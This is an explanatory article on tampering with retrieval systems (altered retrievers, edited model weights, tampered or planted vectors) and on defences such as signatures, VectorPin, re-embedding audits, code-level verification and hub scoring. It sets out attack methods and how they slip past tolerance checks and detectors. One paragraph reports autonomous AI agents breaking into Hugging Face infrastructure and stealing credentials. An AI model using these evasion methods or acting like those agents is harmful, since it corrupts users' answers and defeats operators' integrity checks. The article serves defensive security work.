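A scanner scores a passage's text, sometimes together with the question or the other retrieved passages. Altering the vectors, the search structure or the retriever instead changes which passages the system chooses. If the attacker plants no text, a scanner that reads only the documents will give them the same scores before and after the attack, so it cannot detect the attack any better than by guessing.

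Scanning the retrieved passages can catch a little more, because the attack changes which passages are retrieved. In the shop example, suppose an altered retriever puts the outlet-store passage first when a customer asks about returning an online order. The passage has normal perplexity and contains no instruction. It shares many words with the correct passage, so FilterRAG would probably score the two alike. A language model contains no information about this shop's policy for the passage to contradict, and no other passage repeats "fourteen days".

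The one visible sign is that the passage is about the wrong kind of purchase. A reranker, a second model that reads the question and each passage together, might detect this and move the online-returns passage back to the top. Dai and colleagues agree that a trusted, independently verified reranker may help, but they warn that attackers can alter rerankers too. A reranker also can't restore a passage that the search never fetched, for instance because someone deleted the links to it. If the false fact is in the language model's weights or in a document's adapter, there is no passage to scan.

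Feretzakis and Papaspyridis, whose company develops software in this area, tested three text-level safeguards that might seem to fill part of this gap, and all three fell short. They did not test the safeguards as detectors of altered vectors. They wrote down and dated their hypotheses and success criteria before measuring, but did not deposit them in a public registry.

Semantic screening used a small model, trained to judge whether one text contradicts another, to catch updates that quietly change a fact. Its AUROC was 18%, far below the 50% expected from guessing, because the model classified a near-copy with one changed fact as agreeing with the original. A later, exploratory signal for detecting edited near-copies reached 99.8%, but an attacker can evade it by completely rewording the text.

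The second safeguard was context pruning, which passes only the three most relevant sentences to the language model and could in principle also remove some planted text. It made answers almost three times faster, but the share of correct answers fell from 75% to 44%, even though 96% of the pruned texts still contained the right answer. Most of the drop came from the model declining to answer questions it had previously got right.

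The third was abstention, or refusing to answer when the retrieved passages don't contain the answer. This could limit the damage when an attacker has suppressed the right passage. On SQuAD, a set of reading-comprehension questions, the relevance scores of two retrieval models separated answerable questions from unanswerable ones on the same topic with AUROCs of 69% and 63%, while a question-answering model trained on SQuAD reached 86%. On MS MARCO the order reversed, and the SQuAD-trained model came last at 70%. An operator would therefore have to calibrate abstention on the system's own documents and questions.

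## What do hashes and signatures prove?

Text scanners have little to find when an attacker plants no text. A defender with a trusted copy of the model or index can instead compare the stored numbers with the originals. This reveals any difference, even one caused by a new kind of attack. Hashes make the comparison quick, and digital signatures let people make it without holding the original.

### One changed weight

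A hash function turns a file of any length into a number of fixed length, called the hash. The same file always gives the same hash. Suppose a tiny model has three weights, 12, 7 and 40. A toy hash function starts at zero and takes each weight in turn, multiplying the running total by 31, adding the weight and keeping the remainder after division by 1,009:

0 × 31 + 12 = 12

12 × 31 + 7 = 379

379 × 31 + 40 = 11,789, which leaves a remainder of 690

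If an attacker changes the 7 to an 8, the result becomes 721. Anyone who had written down 690 would know that the model had changed, but not which weight was different or what the change was for.

The toy function is easy to defeat, because the weights 12, 8 and 9 also give 690. Cryptographic hash functions such as SHA-256 mix their input so thoroughly that nobody knows a practical way to find a second file with the same hash. A SHA-256 hash is one of about 10⁷⁷ possible values. In standard text encoding, the words "hello" and "Hello" differ by a single bit, but their SHA-256 hashes begin with 2cf24dba and 185f8db3.

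CAREAttack and ROME change only a small share of a model's weights, but changing even one weight gives the file a new hash. A defender who compares hashes doesn't have to guess which questions the attack targets or set a threshold, and an exact copy of the original never causes a false alarm.

However, harmless changes also alter the hash. For example, storing the weights at lower precision or merging an adapter into them produces a different file. A matching hash shows that two files are the same, but a mismatch doesn't show whether the difference is harmful.

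### Signatures and transparency logs

The trusted hash has to reach the user by a route that the attacker doesn't control. If a website lists the hash next to the download, someone who can replace the file may be able to replace the hash too. A digital signature solves this with a private key that the publisher keeps secret and a public key that anyone may have.

1. The publisher hashes the file and uses the private key to compute a signature from the hash.
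2. The user downloads the file and the signature, and hashes the file again.
3. The user's software checks the signature against the new hash with the public key. The check fails if the file or the signature has changed.

Nobody can feasibly forge a signature without the signer's private key. But anyone can create a key pair, so an attacker can alter a retriever, sign it with their own key and republish it with a valid signature. The user also has to check who signed the file. In Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, which introduces a tool for signing models, the example command for verifying a model specifies the signer's expected identity and the login service that confirms it.

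Anyone who steals a publisher's private key can sign files as that publisher. Transparency logs, which are public lists of signatures that their operators can add to but can't quietly rewrite, make such misuse easier to discover. Many logs hash every entry, then hash the results in pairs, and repeat until one hash remains, called the root. Changing an old entry changes the root, so anyone who kept an earlier root can detect the change. In a log of a million entries, about twenty hashes can prove that a particular entry is included.

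If users accept only logged signatures, the thief has to leave a public record that the real publisher can find. The log doesn't block the bad signature, and it helps only if someone checks it for unexpected entries.

Feretzakis and Papaspyridis combine these tools in what they call knowledge packs, signed bundles of passages and vectors for devices without an internet connection. One key can add passages, but changing an existing passage requires signatures from several editors. The device also tracks versions, so an attacker can't send it an old pack as if it were new. The checks rejected all twelve attacks on the update's structure that the researchers tried.

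### Signing a model

A model usually consists of several files, including the weights, the configuration and the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a format from the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body, for signing these files together. The signing software lists every file with its hash in a manifest, signs the manifest and stores the signature in a separate file. If an attacker swaps the weights, their hash no longer matches the manifest, and changing the manifest to match makes the signature fail.

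A manifest can also cover datasets, so a publisher could presumably sign a vector index in the same way. The publisher may use a company's existing keys, a self-issued certificate, or Sigstore's "keyless" method, which doesn't require the publisher to manage a long-term key. A self-issued certificate is useful only if the user already has a reason to trust it.

Signing began to spread in 2025. The OpenSSF group released version 1.0 of its signing software in April, and NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. HiddenLayer, a security company that helped write the specification, says Google's Kaggle is adopting it too. The listing for Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), released in October, still classed the software as alpha, a label for early versions.

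A safe file format protects against code hidden in a model file. Many older model files use Python's pickle format, which can run such code when someone opens the file. Hugging Face designed safetensors to replace pickle. According to PyTorch's *Safetensors*, a safetensors file contains only a short description and the raw numbers, so loading it can't run code. The format also limits the size of the description to stop malformed files from exhausting the computer's memory. But an altered weight is still an ordinary number, so a retriever with edited weights would load normally.

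Hugging Face, working with EleutherAI and Stability AI, ordered an outside audit of the safetensors software before making it the default, according to EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default*. Trail of Bits' *EleutherAI Security Assessment* (2023) found no high-severity flaws and three of medium severity. One flaw was that the software did not properly check a file's description against the size of its data, so someone could append extra data. These findings concern how safely the software handles files, not whether a model's weights are the ones its developer trained.

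In July 2026, an autonomous system of AI agents broke into part of Hugging Face's production infrastructure, stole credentials and moved through several internal clusters. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or hosted apps. It also made the stronger claim that the company had verified its container images and published software packages as clean. The disclosure did not explain how the models were examined, so it is unclear whether the company compared them with earlier hashes or looked for signs of access in its logs.

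### When there is no original to match

A valid signature shows that the holder of a key approved a file, but not that the file was free of tampering at the time. If someone poisoned the training data before the publisher signed the model, every later copy will match the signed version and contain the same backdoor.

Someone who downloads one of the hundreds of BGE-M3 variants fine-tuned by third parties can check that it matches what its publisher released. The hash of the original BGE-M3 can't show whether the publisher also made a malicious change, because legitimate fine-tuning changes the weights too. Finding such a change requires examining the weights themselves.

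Repeating the fine-tuning from the same data and settings may not supply the missing reference. Computers round the results of their sums, and the rounding depends on the order of the additions, which can vary with the hardware. An honest repeat could therefore give slightly different weights and a completely different hash.

A signed record of each processing step is more practical. The in-toto system produces such records, and *VectorSmuggle* recommends it for the stages before a vector is created. A fine-tuner could use it to document the starting model, the data and the training run. Investigators could then check this history, but they would still have to trust the people and machines that signed each step.

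Adapters make the problem smaller if they remain separate files. The user can check the base model against its developer's signature, which leaves only the adapter without a trusted original. Merging the adapter into the model rules out this check because the merged weights no longer match the signature.

### Changes after the file is loaded

When a system starts, it copies the model's weights from disk into memory and uses that copy to answer questions. A check at download can't detect later changes to that copy. In a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body, Sharif similarly points out that encryption protects a model only during download, and that Sigstore's signatures cover stored model files but not a running model's answers.

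Faulty hardware can flip a bit in memory, turning a 0 into a 1 or the reverse. An attacker can sometimes also cause flips with software that runs on the same machine and electrically disturbs neighbouring memory cells. The effect depends on which bit flips. For a weight of 0.5 stored in the common 32-bit format, flipping the lowest bit changes it by about 0.00000006, while flipping the highest bit of the exponent turns it into about 1.7 × 10³⁸.

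A few large weight changes are more likely to damage a model's answers in general than to insert one chosen fact. The editing methods discussed earlier make small, coordinated changes across a whole matrix, which can hold tens of millions of weights. But someone who can write directly to the running program's memory could make such an edit, and the file on disk would still match its hash.

Several kinds of runtime check can detect changes in memory:

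- Error-correcting memory stores extra bits with each small block of data. Common versions repair one flipped bit in a block and detect two, but larger changes can get through. It also accepts any change that a program makes by writing to memory normally.
- The system can rehash the weights in memory at intervals. For a model with eight billion parameters at two bytes each, this means reading 16 gigabytes every time, and the model may give false answers between checks.
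- The system can keep a short checksum for each small group of weights and test it whenever it reads that group. This detects changes sooner, but a simple sum misses changes that cancel out. The weights 12, 7 and 40 have the same sum as 12, 8 and 39. Keeping the grouping secret makes such a match harder to arrange.

All these checks need a reference that the attacker can't change, and someone who controls the whole machine may be able to switch off the rehashing and checksums. Parametric RAG is harder to check because it changes the model's weights by design for every question. A runtime check would have to verify the base model and each document's adapter separately, then confirm that the system had removed the adapters after answering.

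### Binding a vector to its text

A stored vector is also a sequence of bytes, so it can be hashed and signed like a model file. *VectorSmuggle* proposes VectorPin, which attaches a signed record, or pin, to each vector. For the shop's outlet-store passage, the pin would contain a hash of the text, a hash of the vector, the name of the embedding model, the vector's format and length, and the time of signing. The signature covers all these fields.

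If someone moves the vector five degrees towards the question about online orders, its hash no longer matches the pin, and the verifier reports a tampered vector. If someone edits the passage, the verifier reports a source mismatch. An attacker who rewrites the pin to hide either change can't produce a valid signature without the key. The paper recommends removing a failed record from search and embedding its source text again.

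VectorPin's design lets it detect an altered vector regardless of how far the vector moved, whereas statistical detectors missed some altered vectors in the paper's own tests on data hidden in embeddings. But the system has to compare the stored vector with the pin. VectorPin also allows a quicker check of the signature alone, which would still pass after someone altered the vector. A system that uses only this check while answering questions would have to rely on full audits to catch altered vectors, and the paper suggests running those hourly or nightly.

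A pin leaves several other changes uncovered:

- It always records the embedding model's name, but a hash of the model is optional. An altered retriever with the same name could therefore produce vectors that pass, unless someone also checks the model's hash.
- It covers a single record, so deleting a passage or the links that lead to it causes no failed check. A signed manifest of the whole index could reveal this, but the operator would have to sign it again after every legitimate update.
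- It isn't tied to a particular place in the database by default. Someone could copy a passage, its vector and its pin to another record and they would still pass, unless the operator had included a record identifier in the pin.
- It covers the vector's exact bytes. Databases that keep only a compressed version can't return those bytes, so honest vectors would presumably fail as well.

Operators would currently have to add a scheme like this themselves. *VectorSmuggle* reported that none of the seven vector stores it surveyed (Qdrant, Pinecone, Weaviate, Milvus, Chroma, pgvector and FAISS) had default integrity controls or a built-in test for unusual vectors on arrival. Pinecone and Weaviate logged access by default, while Qdrant and Milvus had access logs that customers needed to switch on. Such logs may record who connected to the database, but not whether a stored vector is still the original.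 VectorPin's developer based the survey on vendors' documentation, and it doesn't cover checks that customers build around these products.

Even a complete set of valid pins doesn't protect against an attacker who controls the signing process. The attacker could give the outlet-store passage a vector close to those of questions about online returns, then sign the passage and vector together. The text, the vector and the signature would all pass verification, because a pin records which vector belongs to a passage but doesn't test whether the embedding model would produce that vector from the text.

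## How can stored vectors be checked against their text?

Anyone with a passage's text and a trusted copy of the retriever can embed the text again and check whether the result matches the stored vector. A signature doesn't test this match. Suppose an attacker has turned the outlet-store passage's vector towards questions about online orders. The new vector will still point in the original direction, so comparing the two will reveal the change.

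The hard part is deciding how far a stored vector may differ from one recomputed from its text. Unaltered vectors often differ slightly, so requiring an exact match raises false alarms, but allowing some difference lets an attacker make changes small enough to pass the check. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis measured how much an attacker can do with such changes, in what appears to be the only study of the question so far.

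### Why the same text can give different vectors

Computers usually store fractions in floating-point format, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds away the rest. With three digits, 1,230 + 23.4 comes to 1,250 instead of 1,253.4. The computer rounds after every addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines, gives an extreme example with 0.1, 10²⁰ and −10²⁰. The total is 0.1 if the computer adds the two huge numbers first, but 0 if it starts by adding 0.1 to 10²⁰, because rounding removes the 0.1.

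A retriever performs many additions for each passage, and the software uses an order of addition that runs fast on the available hardware. That order can depend on the batch size, the number of texts processed together. When Thinking Machines repeated one matrix multiplication a thousand times on a graphics processor, every result was identical. In a second test, the same row of numbers gave different results when processed alone and as part of a large batch.

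Different processors can also produce slightly different vectors from the same text. Gudur (2025), in *Valori*, embedded the same short texts on a Windows PC and a MacBook with all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small open retriever. All five of the numbers Gudur inspected differed between the machines. The first was about −0.064 on both and differed by roughly 0.00000003. The cosine similarity between the two versions of a vector was above 0.9999, so they pointed in almost the same direction, but their hashes would not have matched.

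Changing the number format has a larger effect. Wang and Tallent (2025), in *On The Reproducibility Limitations of RAG Systems*, ran three retrievers five times in each of eight configurations and got identical vectors whenever the configuration stayed the same. Switching from 32-bit numbers to one of two common 16-bit formats moved the vectors by about 0.0006 or 0.006, depending on the format, which for vectors of length 1 is an angle of about 0.03 or 0.4 degrees.

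The largest differences come from dynamic INT8 quantisation, which speeds up a model by rounding its intermediate numbers to 256 levels while it runs. In a common version, the software sets the spacing of the levels from all the texts in the batch:

spacing = (largest value in the batch − smallest value in the batch) / 255

Suppose the values in a batch run from −1 to 1. The spacing between rounded values is 0.0078, so 0.10 rounds to 0.102. If another text in the batch contains a 3, the spacing doubles to 0.0157, and 0.10 rounds to 0.094. A passage's vector therefore depends on which other passages share its batch. Foerster, Shumailov and colleagues (2026), in *Quantamination*, report that two general-purpose tools, ONNX Runtime and PyTorch, work this way by default when they apply dynamic INT8 quantisation. Most software built for serving language models sets a separate spacing for each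 token at this precision, which removes the dependence on other texts.

Feretzakis and Papaspyridis measured how much changing the processor or the batch altered vectors in ONNX Runtime. With ordinary 32-bit numbers, no value in a vector differed by more than 0.0000002 between an Intel-type desktop processor and the ARM processor of a Raspberry Pi. With dynamic INT8, changing the batch moved some values by up to 0.03, more than 100,000 times as much.

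### The margin law

A verifier can allow for these differences by accepting a stored vector if its cosine similarity to the fresh one is at least some tolerance t. This accepts every vector within an angle of arccos t of the fresh one, and an attacker can pick the most useful of them.

Whether that is enough to change the top result depends on how close the contest was. For a question q, let θ_right be the angle between the question and the right passage, and θ_rival the angle between the question and its nearest competitor. The margin is

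m(q) = θ_rival − θ_right

The attacker gains most by turning the competitor's vector straight towards the question. If the check allows a turn of α = arccos t, the competitor's angle falls from θ_rival to θ_rival − α, or to zero if α is larger than θ_rival. A turn in any other direction brings the vector less close to the question. The competitor therefore takes first place if

θ_rival − α < θ_right, which is the same as m(q) < α

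The share of questions open to this attack follows by counting:

exposed share at tolerance t = share of questions with m(q) < arccos t

Feretzakis and Papaspyridis call this the margin law. In the shop example, the online-returns passage lies 30 degrees from the customer's question and the outlet passage 35 degrees, so the margin is 5 degrees. Turning the outlet vector 6 degrees toward the question leaves it 29 degrees away and puts it first. The cosine of 6 degrees is 0.9945, so a check with a tolerance of 0.99 accepts the altered vector and a check with a tolerance of 0.999 rejects it. The stricter check allows a turn of at most 2.56 degrees, which leaves the outlet passage at least 32.44 degrees from the question and still second.

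An attacker who can also alter the right passage's vector can close twice the gap, by turning that vector away from the question and the competitor's toward it. Turning each vector by 2.56 degrees puts the outlet passage at 32.44 degrees from the question and the online passage at 32.56, so the outlet passage ranks first and even the 0.999 check doesn't detect the change. The figures below assume that the attacker moves only the competitor, so they are too low for an attacker who can write to the whole index.

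An operator can apply the law without running an attack, using a set of honest vectors, a log of real questions and a record of which passage answers each one. If five questions have margins of 0.5, 2, 4, 7 and 12 degrees, a tolerance of 0.999 leaves two of them open to attack and a tolerance of 0.99 leaves four. In a test on the researchers' 300-question set, the law's predictions matched the results of a simulated attack at every tolerance, as expected, because the simulation is based on the same geometry. Only the size of the margins in real collections had to be measured.

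### How close the contests are

Feretzakis and Papaspyridis used five English collections. One came from SQuAD, the reading-comprehension questions mentioned earlier. The other four came from BEIR, a standard group of retrieval tests, and covered scientific claims (SciFact), nutrition and medicine (NFCorpus), debating arguments (ArguAna) and personal finance (FiQA). They used two retrievers, BGE-M3 (the model that CAREAttack altered) and the much smaller MiniLM.

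Half of the SQuAD questions had margins below 5.2 degrees with BGE-M3 and below 7.4 degrees with MiniLM. One in twenty had a margin below 0.6 degrees with BGE-M3 and below 0.8 degrees with MiniLM. The table shows the share of SQuAD questions exposed to an attacker who knows the exact question, and the share exposed to one who knows the target passage and other questions about it but not the user's wording.

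| Tolerance | Allowed angle | BGE-M3, question known | MiniLM, question known | BGE-M3, wording unknown | MiniLM, wording unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99999976 | 0.04° | 0.49% | 0.24% | 0.05% | 0.03% |
| 0.999 | 2.56° | 24.6% | 16.8% | 4.5% | 2.3% |
| 0.99 | 8.11° | 74.9% | 54.7% | 21.7% | 10.2% |
| 0.95 | 18.19° | 99.6% | 91.9% | 62.2% | 30.8% |
| 0.904 | 25.31° | 100% | 98.4% | 81.2% | 44.0% |

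The first row corresponds to the largest difference the researchers saw between two processors using 32-bit numbers. Across all five collections, this tolerance exposed between 0% and 5.5% of questions. The highest figure comes from ArguAna with BGE-M3, where 23 of 420 questions were exposed. In 18 of those cases, the competitor was an exact copy of the right document, so replacing one with the other does no harm. Without such duplicates, no collection had more than 1.2% of questions exposed.

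The last row uses a tolerance wide enough for dynamic INT8. The researchers embedded 1,745 short passages with MiniLM on a Raspberry Pi 5, once in 32-bit numbers and once in INT8, and set the tolerance so that about one honest vector in a thousand would fail. The resulting tolerance, 0.904, exposed 98% to 100% of questions in every collection. They calibrated it only for MiniLM, so the BGE-M3 figures in that row show what the same angle would expose, but a BGE-M3 verifier might need a different tolerance.

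This result is alarming but avoidable, because the wide tolerance is necessary only when one side computes in 32-bit numbers and the other in INT8. A verifier that also uses 32-bit numbers can set its tolerance near 0.04 degrees. On the Raspberry Pi, checking the whole collection this way would have taken 73 seconds instead of 42.

Experience with a related problem also suggests that narrow tolerances can work. *TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2025) checks whether a rented computer ran the agreed model by comparing the output of each operation inside the model with error ranges measured on four types of graphics processor. In tests on four models, attacks that stayed inside these ranges never changed the model's result. Looser ranges, based on the worst rounding error that the arithmetic permits, let up to 2.4% of attacks through on Qwen3-8B, a language model. Unlike a check of stored vectors,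 which places a single limit on the final output, TAO places a tight limit on every step. In both studies, though, the danger came mainly from tolerances much wider than ordinary rounding noise.

### What the percentages count

The law measures exposure separately for each question. A figure of 25% means that, for any one question in that quarter, an attacker could change the top result by altering one vector. A single altered index wouldn't necessarily mislead a quarter of all customers, because turning the outlet passage's vector towards a question about online returns may turn it away from a question about gift cards, and the check limits the total turn.

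The percentages also exclude questions the retriever already got wrong. On SQuAD, it ranked the right passage first for 78% of questions with BGE-M3 and 70% with MiniLM. The 25% exposure with BGE-M3 at a tolerance of 0.999 is therefore about 19% of all answerable questions.

A third limit is that the nearest competitor may be harmless. It could be a near-copy with the same answer, or an unrelated passage that leads the language model to output "I don't know". An attacker who wants one particular passage to appear usually has to turn its vector much further. The law also ignores the verifier's rounding noise, which matters only at the smallest tolerances.

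All these results come from a single preprint by two researchers with a commercial interest in the area. They released a log of 34 deviations and exploratory analyses, though it omits experiments that the paper doesn't report. They also released their code and data, so others can repeat the work, but nobody appears to have published a replication yet. Although the geometry doesn't need replication, the sizes of the margins and the performance of the defences do.

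### Compressed vectors

Large indexes rarely keep vectors at full precision. A vector of 1,024 numbers takes 4,096 bytes in 32-bit format, so databases often use vector quantisation, which replaces the vector with a shorter code. *The Faiss library* (Douze, Johnson and colleagues, 2024) describes the main formats in FAISS, Meta's open search library, whose methods several database companies use or have rebuilt. An encoder turns the vector into a code, a decoder turns the code back into an approximate vector, and the search ranks passages by that approximation.

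Scalar quantisation rounds each number to one of a fixed set of levels. Four bits (SQ4) give 16 levels. If these are evenly spaced from −1 to 1, 0.30 becomes 0.333. Eight bits (SQ8) give 256 levels, and 0.30 becomes 0.302. Product quantisation cuts the vector into short pieces and matches each one to the closest entry in a codebook, a list of typical pieces learned from the collection. The index stores only that entry's position in the list. If each piece has eight numbers and the codebook has 256 entries per piece, the 4,096 bytes shrink to 128. Binary codes record only whether each number is positive or negative, and also take 128 bytes.

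An auditor who compares a compressed stored vector with a fresh full-precision one must allow for compression error. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis set the tolerance for each format at the largest error they found in an unaltered vector, so that no unaltered vector would fail. They then applied the margin law to all five collections and both retrievers.

| Storage format | Bits per number | Largest honest error | Questions exposed |
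|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit floating point | 16 | 0.03° | 0–5.2% |
| SQ8 | 8 | 0.35–0.56° | 2–15% |
| SQ4 | 4 | 5.8–9.6° | 55–89% |
| Product quantisation | 1 | 23–40° | about 100% |
| Binary codes | 1 | 41–47° | 100% |

An operator who can accept some false alarms could set a tighter tolerance, which would leave fewer questions open to attack. This would help little for the two shortest formats, because their errors are several times larger than a typical margin.

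The researchers also carried out the attack on a real FAISS index that held 57,638 FiQA documents in product-quantised form. They drew 60 target questions at random. For each, they chose an irrelevant document ranked between 11th and 60th and altered its stored code. All 60 altered vectors passed the audit, which had a tolerance of 38 degrees. The chosen document ranked first for 25% of the targets (95% confidence interval 16% to 37%).

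The 25% figure is far below the 100% that the margin law gives for the same index, but the two figures measure different things. The law assumes an attacker who can turn a vector to any position and use the nearest competitor. In the real index, the attacker could choose only from combinations of codebook entries and started with a lower-ranked document. The researchers also used a simple search for the altered codes, so they regard 25% as a minimum.

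### From a changed ranking to a wrong answer

A hijacked ranking matters only if it changes what the user reads. To test whether it does, Feretzakis and Papaspyridis ran a complete RAG system on the Raspberry Pi, using Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, to write the answers. They added the editorial note mentioned earlier, which denies that the collection has the answer. For each of 100 answerable questions, they gave the note a vector as close to the question as it could be while still passing the check.

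With the INT8 tolerance of 0.904, the note reached the top three passages for 94% of the questions, and the share of correct answers fell from 75% to 39%. With a tolerance of 0.999, the note reached the top three for only 2%, and 74% of the answers were correct. Under the margin law, the same 0.999 tolerance exposes 17% to 25% of questions. The note's 2% is much lower because the note is about a different subject and starts far from every question, while the competitor in the margin law is already close.

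Almost all the lost answers became refusals, which rose from 13% to 50%, while wrong answers stayed about the same (12% before and 11% after). The experiment shows that altered vectors can make an assistant withhold facts in its documents, but not how often they would make it state something false. Testing that would require a passage with a misleading answer instead of a note stating that it contains no answer.

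### Removing the tolerance

The simplest remedy is for the device to discard the supplied vectors, embed the texts itself and search only its own vectors. A publisher's altered vectors then have no effect. On the Raspberry Pi, embedding the passages took little more than a minute with MiniLM and 29 minutes with the larger BGE-M3.

An exact comparison also works if the publisher and the verifier can reproduce each other's arithmetic. The repeat runs by Wang and Tallent suggest that identical hardware, software and settings may be enough, provided both sides also process the texts in the same batches or use software that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. They could also do all the arithmetic in integers, which don't need rounding in the same way. Gudur built a vector store that uses integer arithmetic, and a copy moved from one type of processor to another kept the same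 hash. But the store converts vectors to integers only after the retriever has produced them, so it can't remove differences that arise during embedding.

### Comparing codes instead of vectors

For compressed indexes there is a better option, which Feretzakis and Papaspyridis call code-level verification. The verifier compresses the fresh vector in the same way as the stored one and compares the two codes. Compression error no longer matters, because both sides have it. The procedure has five steps:

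1. The verifier embeds the text with its own trusted copy of the retriever.
2. It compresses the new vector with a trusted codebook, or with trusted levels for scalar quantisation.
3. It marks an entry of the code as ambiguous if its own value lies so close to a boundary that rounding noise could have tipped it into the neighbouring code. The width of this zone is the guard band.
4. It accepts the stored vector only if every entry equals its own, apart from ambiguous entries, which may also equal the neighbour.
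5. It overwrites the stored code with its own. The researchers call this step canonicalisation.

In the earlier SQ4 example, the boundary between the levels 0.200 and 0.333 is 0.26667. If the verifier computes 0.3000000 and the publisher computed 0.3000001, both values round to 0.333, which removes the noise. If the verifier computes 0.2666668, noise could have put the publisher's value on either side of the boundary, so the verifier accepts both levels and then writes 0.333. A stored level of 0.467 would fail in either case.

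This leaves an attacker almost no way to alter a stored vector undetected. The search uses only the decoded vector, which can't change unless at least one entry of the code changes. A single wrong entry outside the guard band is enough for a rejection, whereas a tolerance check would accept many changed entries if each change was small enough.

The guard band is needed because codes in the finer formats fail to match exactly too often, even when the vectors are unaltered. In comparisons between graphics and central processors, only about 91% of unaltered BGE-M3 vectors in SQ8 format had identical codes, which would mean about 90,000 false alarms in an index of a million vectors. A guard band of 0.000003 removed all the false alarms in the samples. For MiniLM, where about 99% of codes already matched, a band of 0.0000003 was enough. A tolerance check fails on product-quantised formats, but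 they are the easiest to verify by code. Their codes matched in at least 99.995% of cases without a guard band, because their coarse steps absorb nearly all the noise.

Without the final overwriting step, a dishonest publisher could choose the level that helped it more at each ambiguous entry. At the calibrated widths, this exposed no SQuAD questions with MiniLM and at most 0.16% with BGE-M3. Overwriting the code removes that choice. It would also repair an altered index without the comparison, but then nobody would learn of the tampering. On the FAISS index, the full procedure detected and replaced all 60 altered codes.

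The absence of false alarms needs some caution because the researchers chose each guard band as the narrowest they had tried that accepted every vector in the same sample. Even if they had fixed the band in advance, a clean result on the 5,000 documents in the BGE-M3 sample would be compatible with a false alarm rate of up to about 0.06%, or 600 per million vectors. The researchers recommend that operators measure the noise between their own machines and repeat the measurement after any change of model, software or hardware.

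### What the check depends on, and what it costs

Recomputing with an altered retriever would only reproduce the attacker's vectors. The codebook also has to come from someone other than the party whose codes are being checked, since a rigged codebook could decode a normal-looking code into a different vector. The verifier also has to use the same settings as the publisher. If the publisher cuts texts off at 512 tokens and the verifier at 256, long passages will fail the check even if nobody has altered them.

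The check confirms only that a vector matches its text. It does not detect a false passage planted with a correctly computed vector, or altered graph links in an index whose vectors are intact. Someone could also alter the vectors afterward, so the operator has to protect the index or repeat the check.

Most of the work in checking the vectors is embedding the texts again. On the Raspberry Pi, the language model normally wrote about five tokens per second. Verifying eight passages per second while it ran slowed it by 23% to 31% and at least roughly doubled the longest pauses between tokens. At that rate, checking all 1,745 passages would take under four minutes. Embedding at full speed slowed the language model by 65% to 74%. These measurements used the INT8 version of MiniLM, whose vectors vary too much for a strict check. The 32-bit version takes about 1.75 times as long, so it would presumably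 slow the language model further.

On a laptop with an Apple M2 chip, MiniLM embedded all 57,638 FiQA documents in 106 seconds, while BGE-M3 took 462 seconds to embed 5,000. At those speeds, a million documents would take about half an hour with MiniLM and about 26 hours with BGE-M3. A company with server hardware could run the audit much faster, either overnight or whenever new vectors arrive. But the audit requires the original text of every passage and the exact retriever that produced the vectors, and an index that someone else built may come with neither.

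## Can suspicious vectors be found without recomputing them?

Li and colleagues report that embedding 138 million documents took more than ten hours on eight high-end graphics processors. They estimate that OpenAI would charge about $166 or $1,079 for the same job, depending on the embedding model. They call re-embedding a whole collection impractical for frequent use, but it seems affordable for a single audit.

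An auditor who can't recompute the vectors, for lack of the budget, the texts or the retriever, can still count how often each vector appears in search results and check whether its values resemble those of the other vectors.

### Why some vectors turn up everywhere

In any large index, some vectors appear in the results for far more questions than others. Researchers call these vectors hubs and the phenomenon hubness. The basic measure is a count over a set of test questions:

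N_k(x) = number of test questions whose k nearest stored vectors include x

Running 1,000 test questions with k = 10 returns 10,000 results. In an index of 5,000 vectors, each vector therefore appears in the results twice on average, and one that appears 300 times is a hub.

Hubs arise naturally among vectors with many dimensions. Suppose each vector has 1,000 numbers, and each number varies independently around its average with a variance of 1. A typical vector then lies about √1,000 ≈ 31.6 from the centre of the collection, while two typical vectors lie about √2,000 ≈ 44.7 apart, because both vary. With so many dimensions, most distances are close to these values, so a vector at the centre would be closer to almost every stored vector than any other stored vector is. In two dimensions, by contrast, most points have many neighbours closer than the centre.

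In simulations by Li and colleagues, the centre was almost never the nearest neighbour in ten dimensions but always was in 1,000. Real collections contain many topics, which weakens the effect of a single centre. But when the researchers divided real vectors into clusters of about 100, a cluster's centre was the nearest neighbour at least 74% of the time. The regions around these centres are nearly empty in practice, so few stored vectors compete with one placed there.

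### Scoring the counts

To decide which counts are suspicious, an auditor needs a scale. Suppose ten vectors have counts of 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, 6, 40 and 40, and an attacker planted the last two. The ordinary z-score subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation. Here the mean is 11.2 and the standard deviation 14.4, so the planted vectors score only

(40 − 11.2) / 14.4 = 2.0

A common alarm level is 3, so neither would be flagged. Even counts of 400 would score about 2, because higher counts also raise the standard deviation. If a share p of the vectors have the same very high count and the rest have counts near zero, the high ones score about √((1 − p)/p). This score is about 10 when 1% of the vectors are hubs, but only 3 when 10% are.

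A robust score uses medians instead. The median count is 4.5. The distances from it are 0.5 for four vectors, 1.5 for three, 2.5 for one and 35.5 for the two planted vectors. The median of these distances, called the median absolute deviation (MAD), is 1.5.

robust score = (count − median) / (1.4826 × MAD)

The factor 1.4826 puts the MAD on the same scale as the standard deviation for bell-shaped data. The planted vectors now score 16, while the honest vector with a count of 6 scores 0.7.

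In a real index, most vectors may never appear in the results for the test questions, so the median count and the MAD can both be zero. Li and colleagues avoid this by taking the median over positive counts only. *When Global Gating Is Enough* (Pathak and Sharma, 2026) sets a minimum value for the divisor.

### The Black-Hole Attack

Li and colleagues' Black-Hole Attack creates hubs on purpose. It adds vectors in the empty central regions of an index, where they lie close to many questions without being aimed at any particular one. In the main tests, the added vectors made up 1% of the index. With exact search, they filled 68% to 77% of the top ten places on HotpotQA, 47% to 58% on Natural Questions and 30% to 55% on MS MARCO, depending on the retriever. At least one of them appeared in the top ten for 90% to 94% of HotpotQA questions. In a complete RAG system, the F1 score on HotpotQA fell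 from 51.8 to 37.0.

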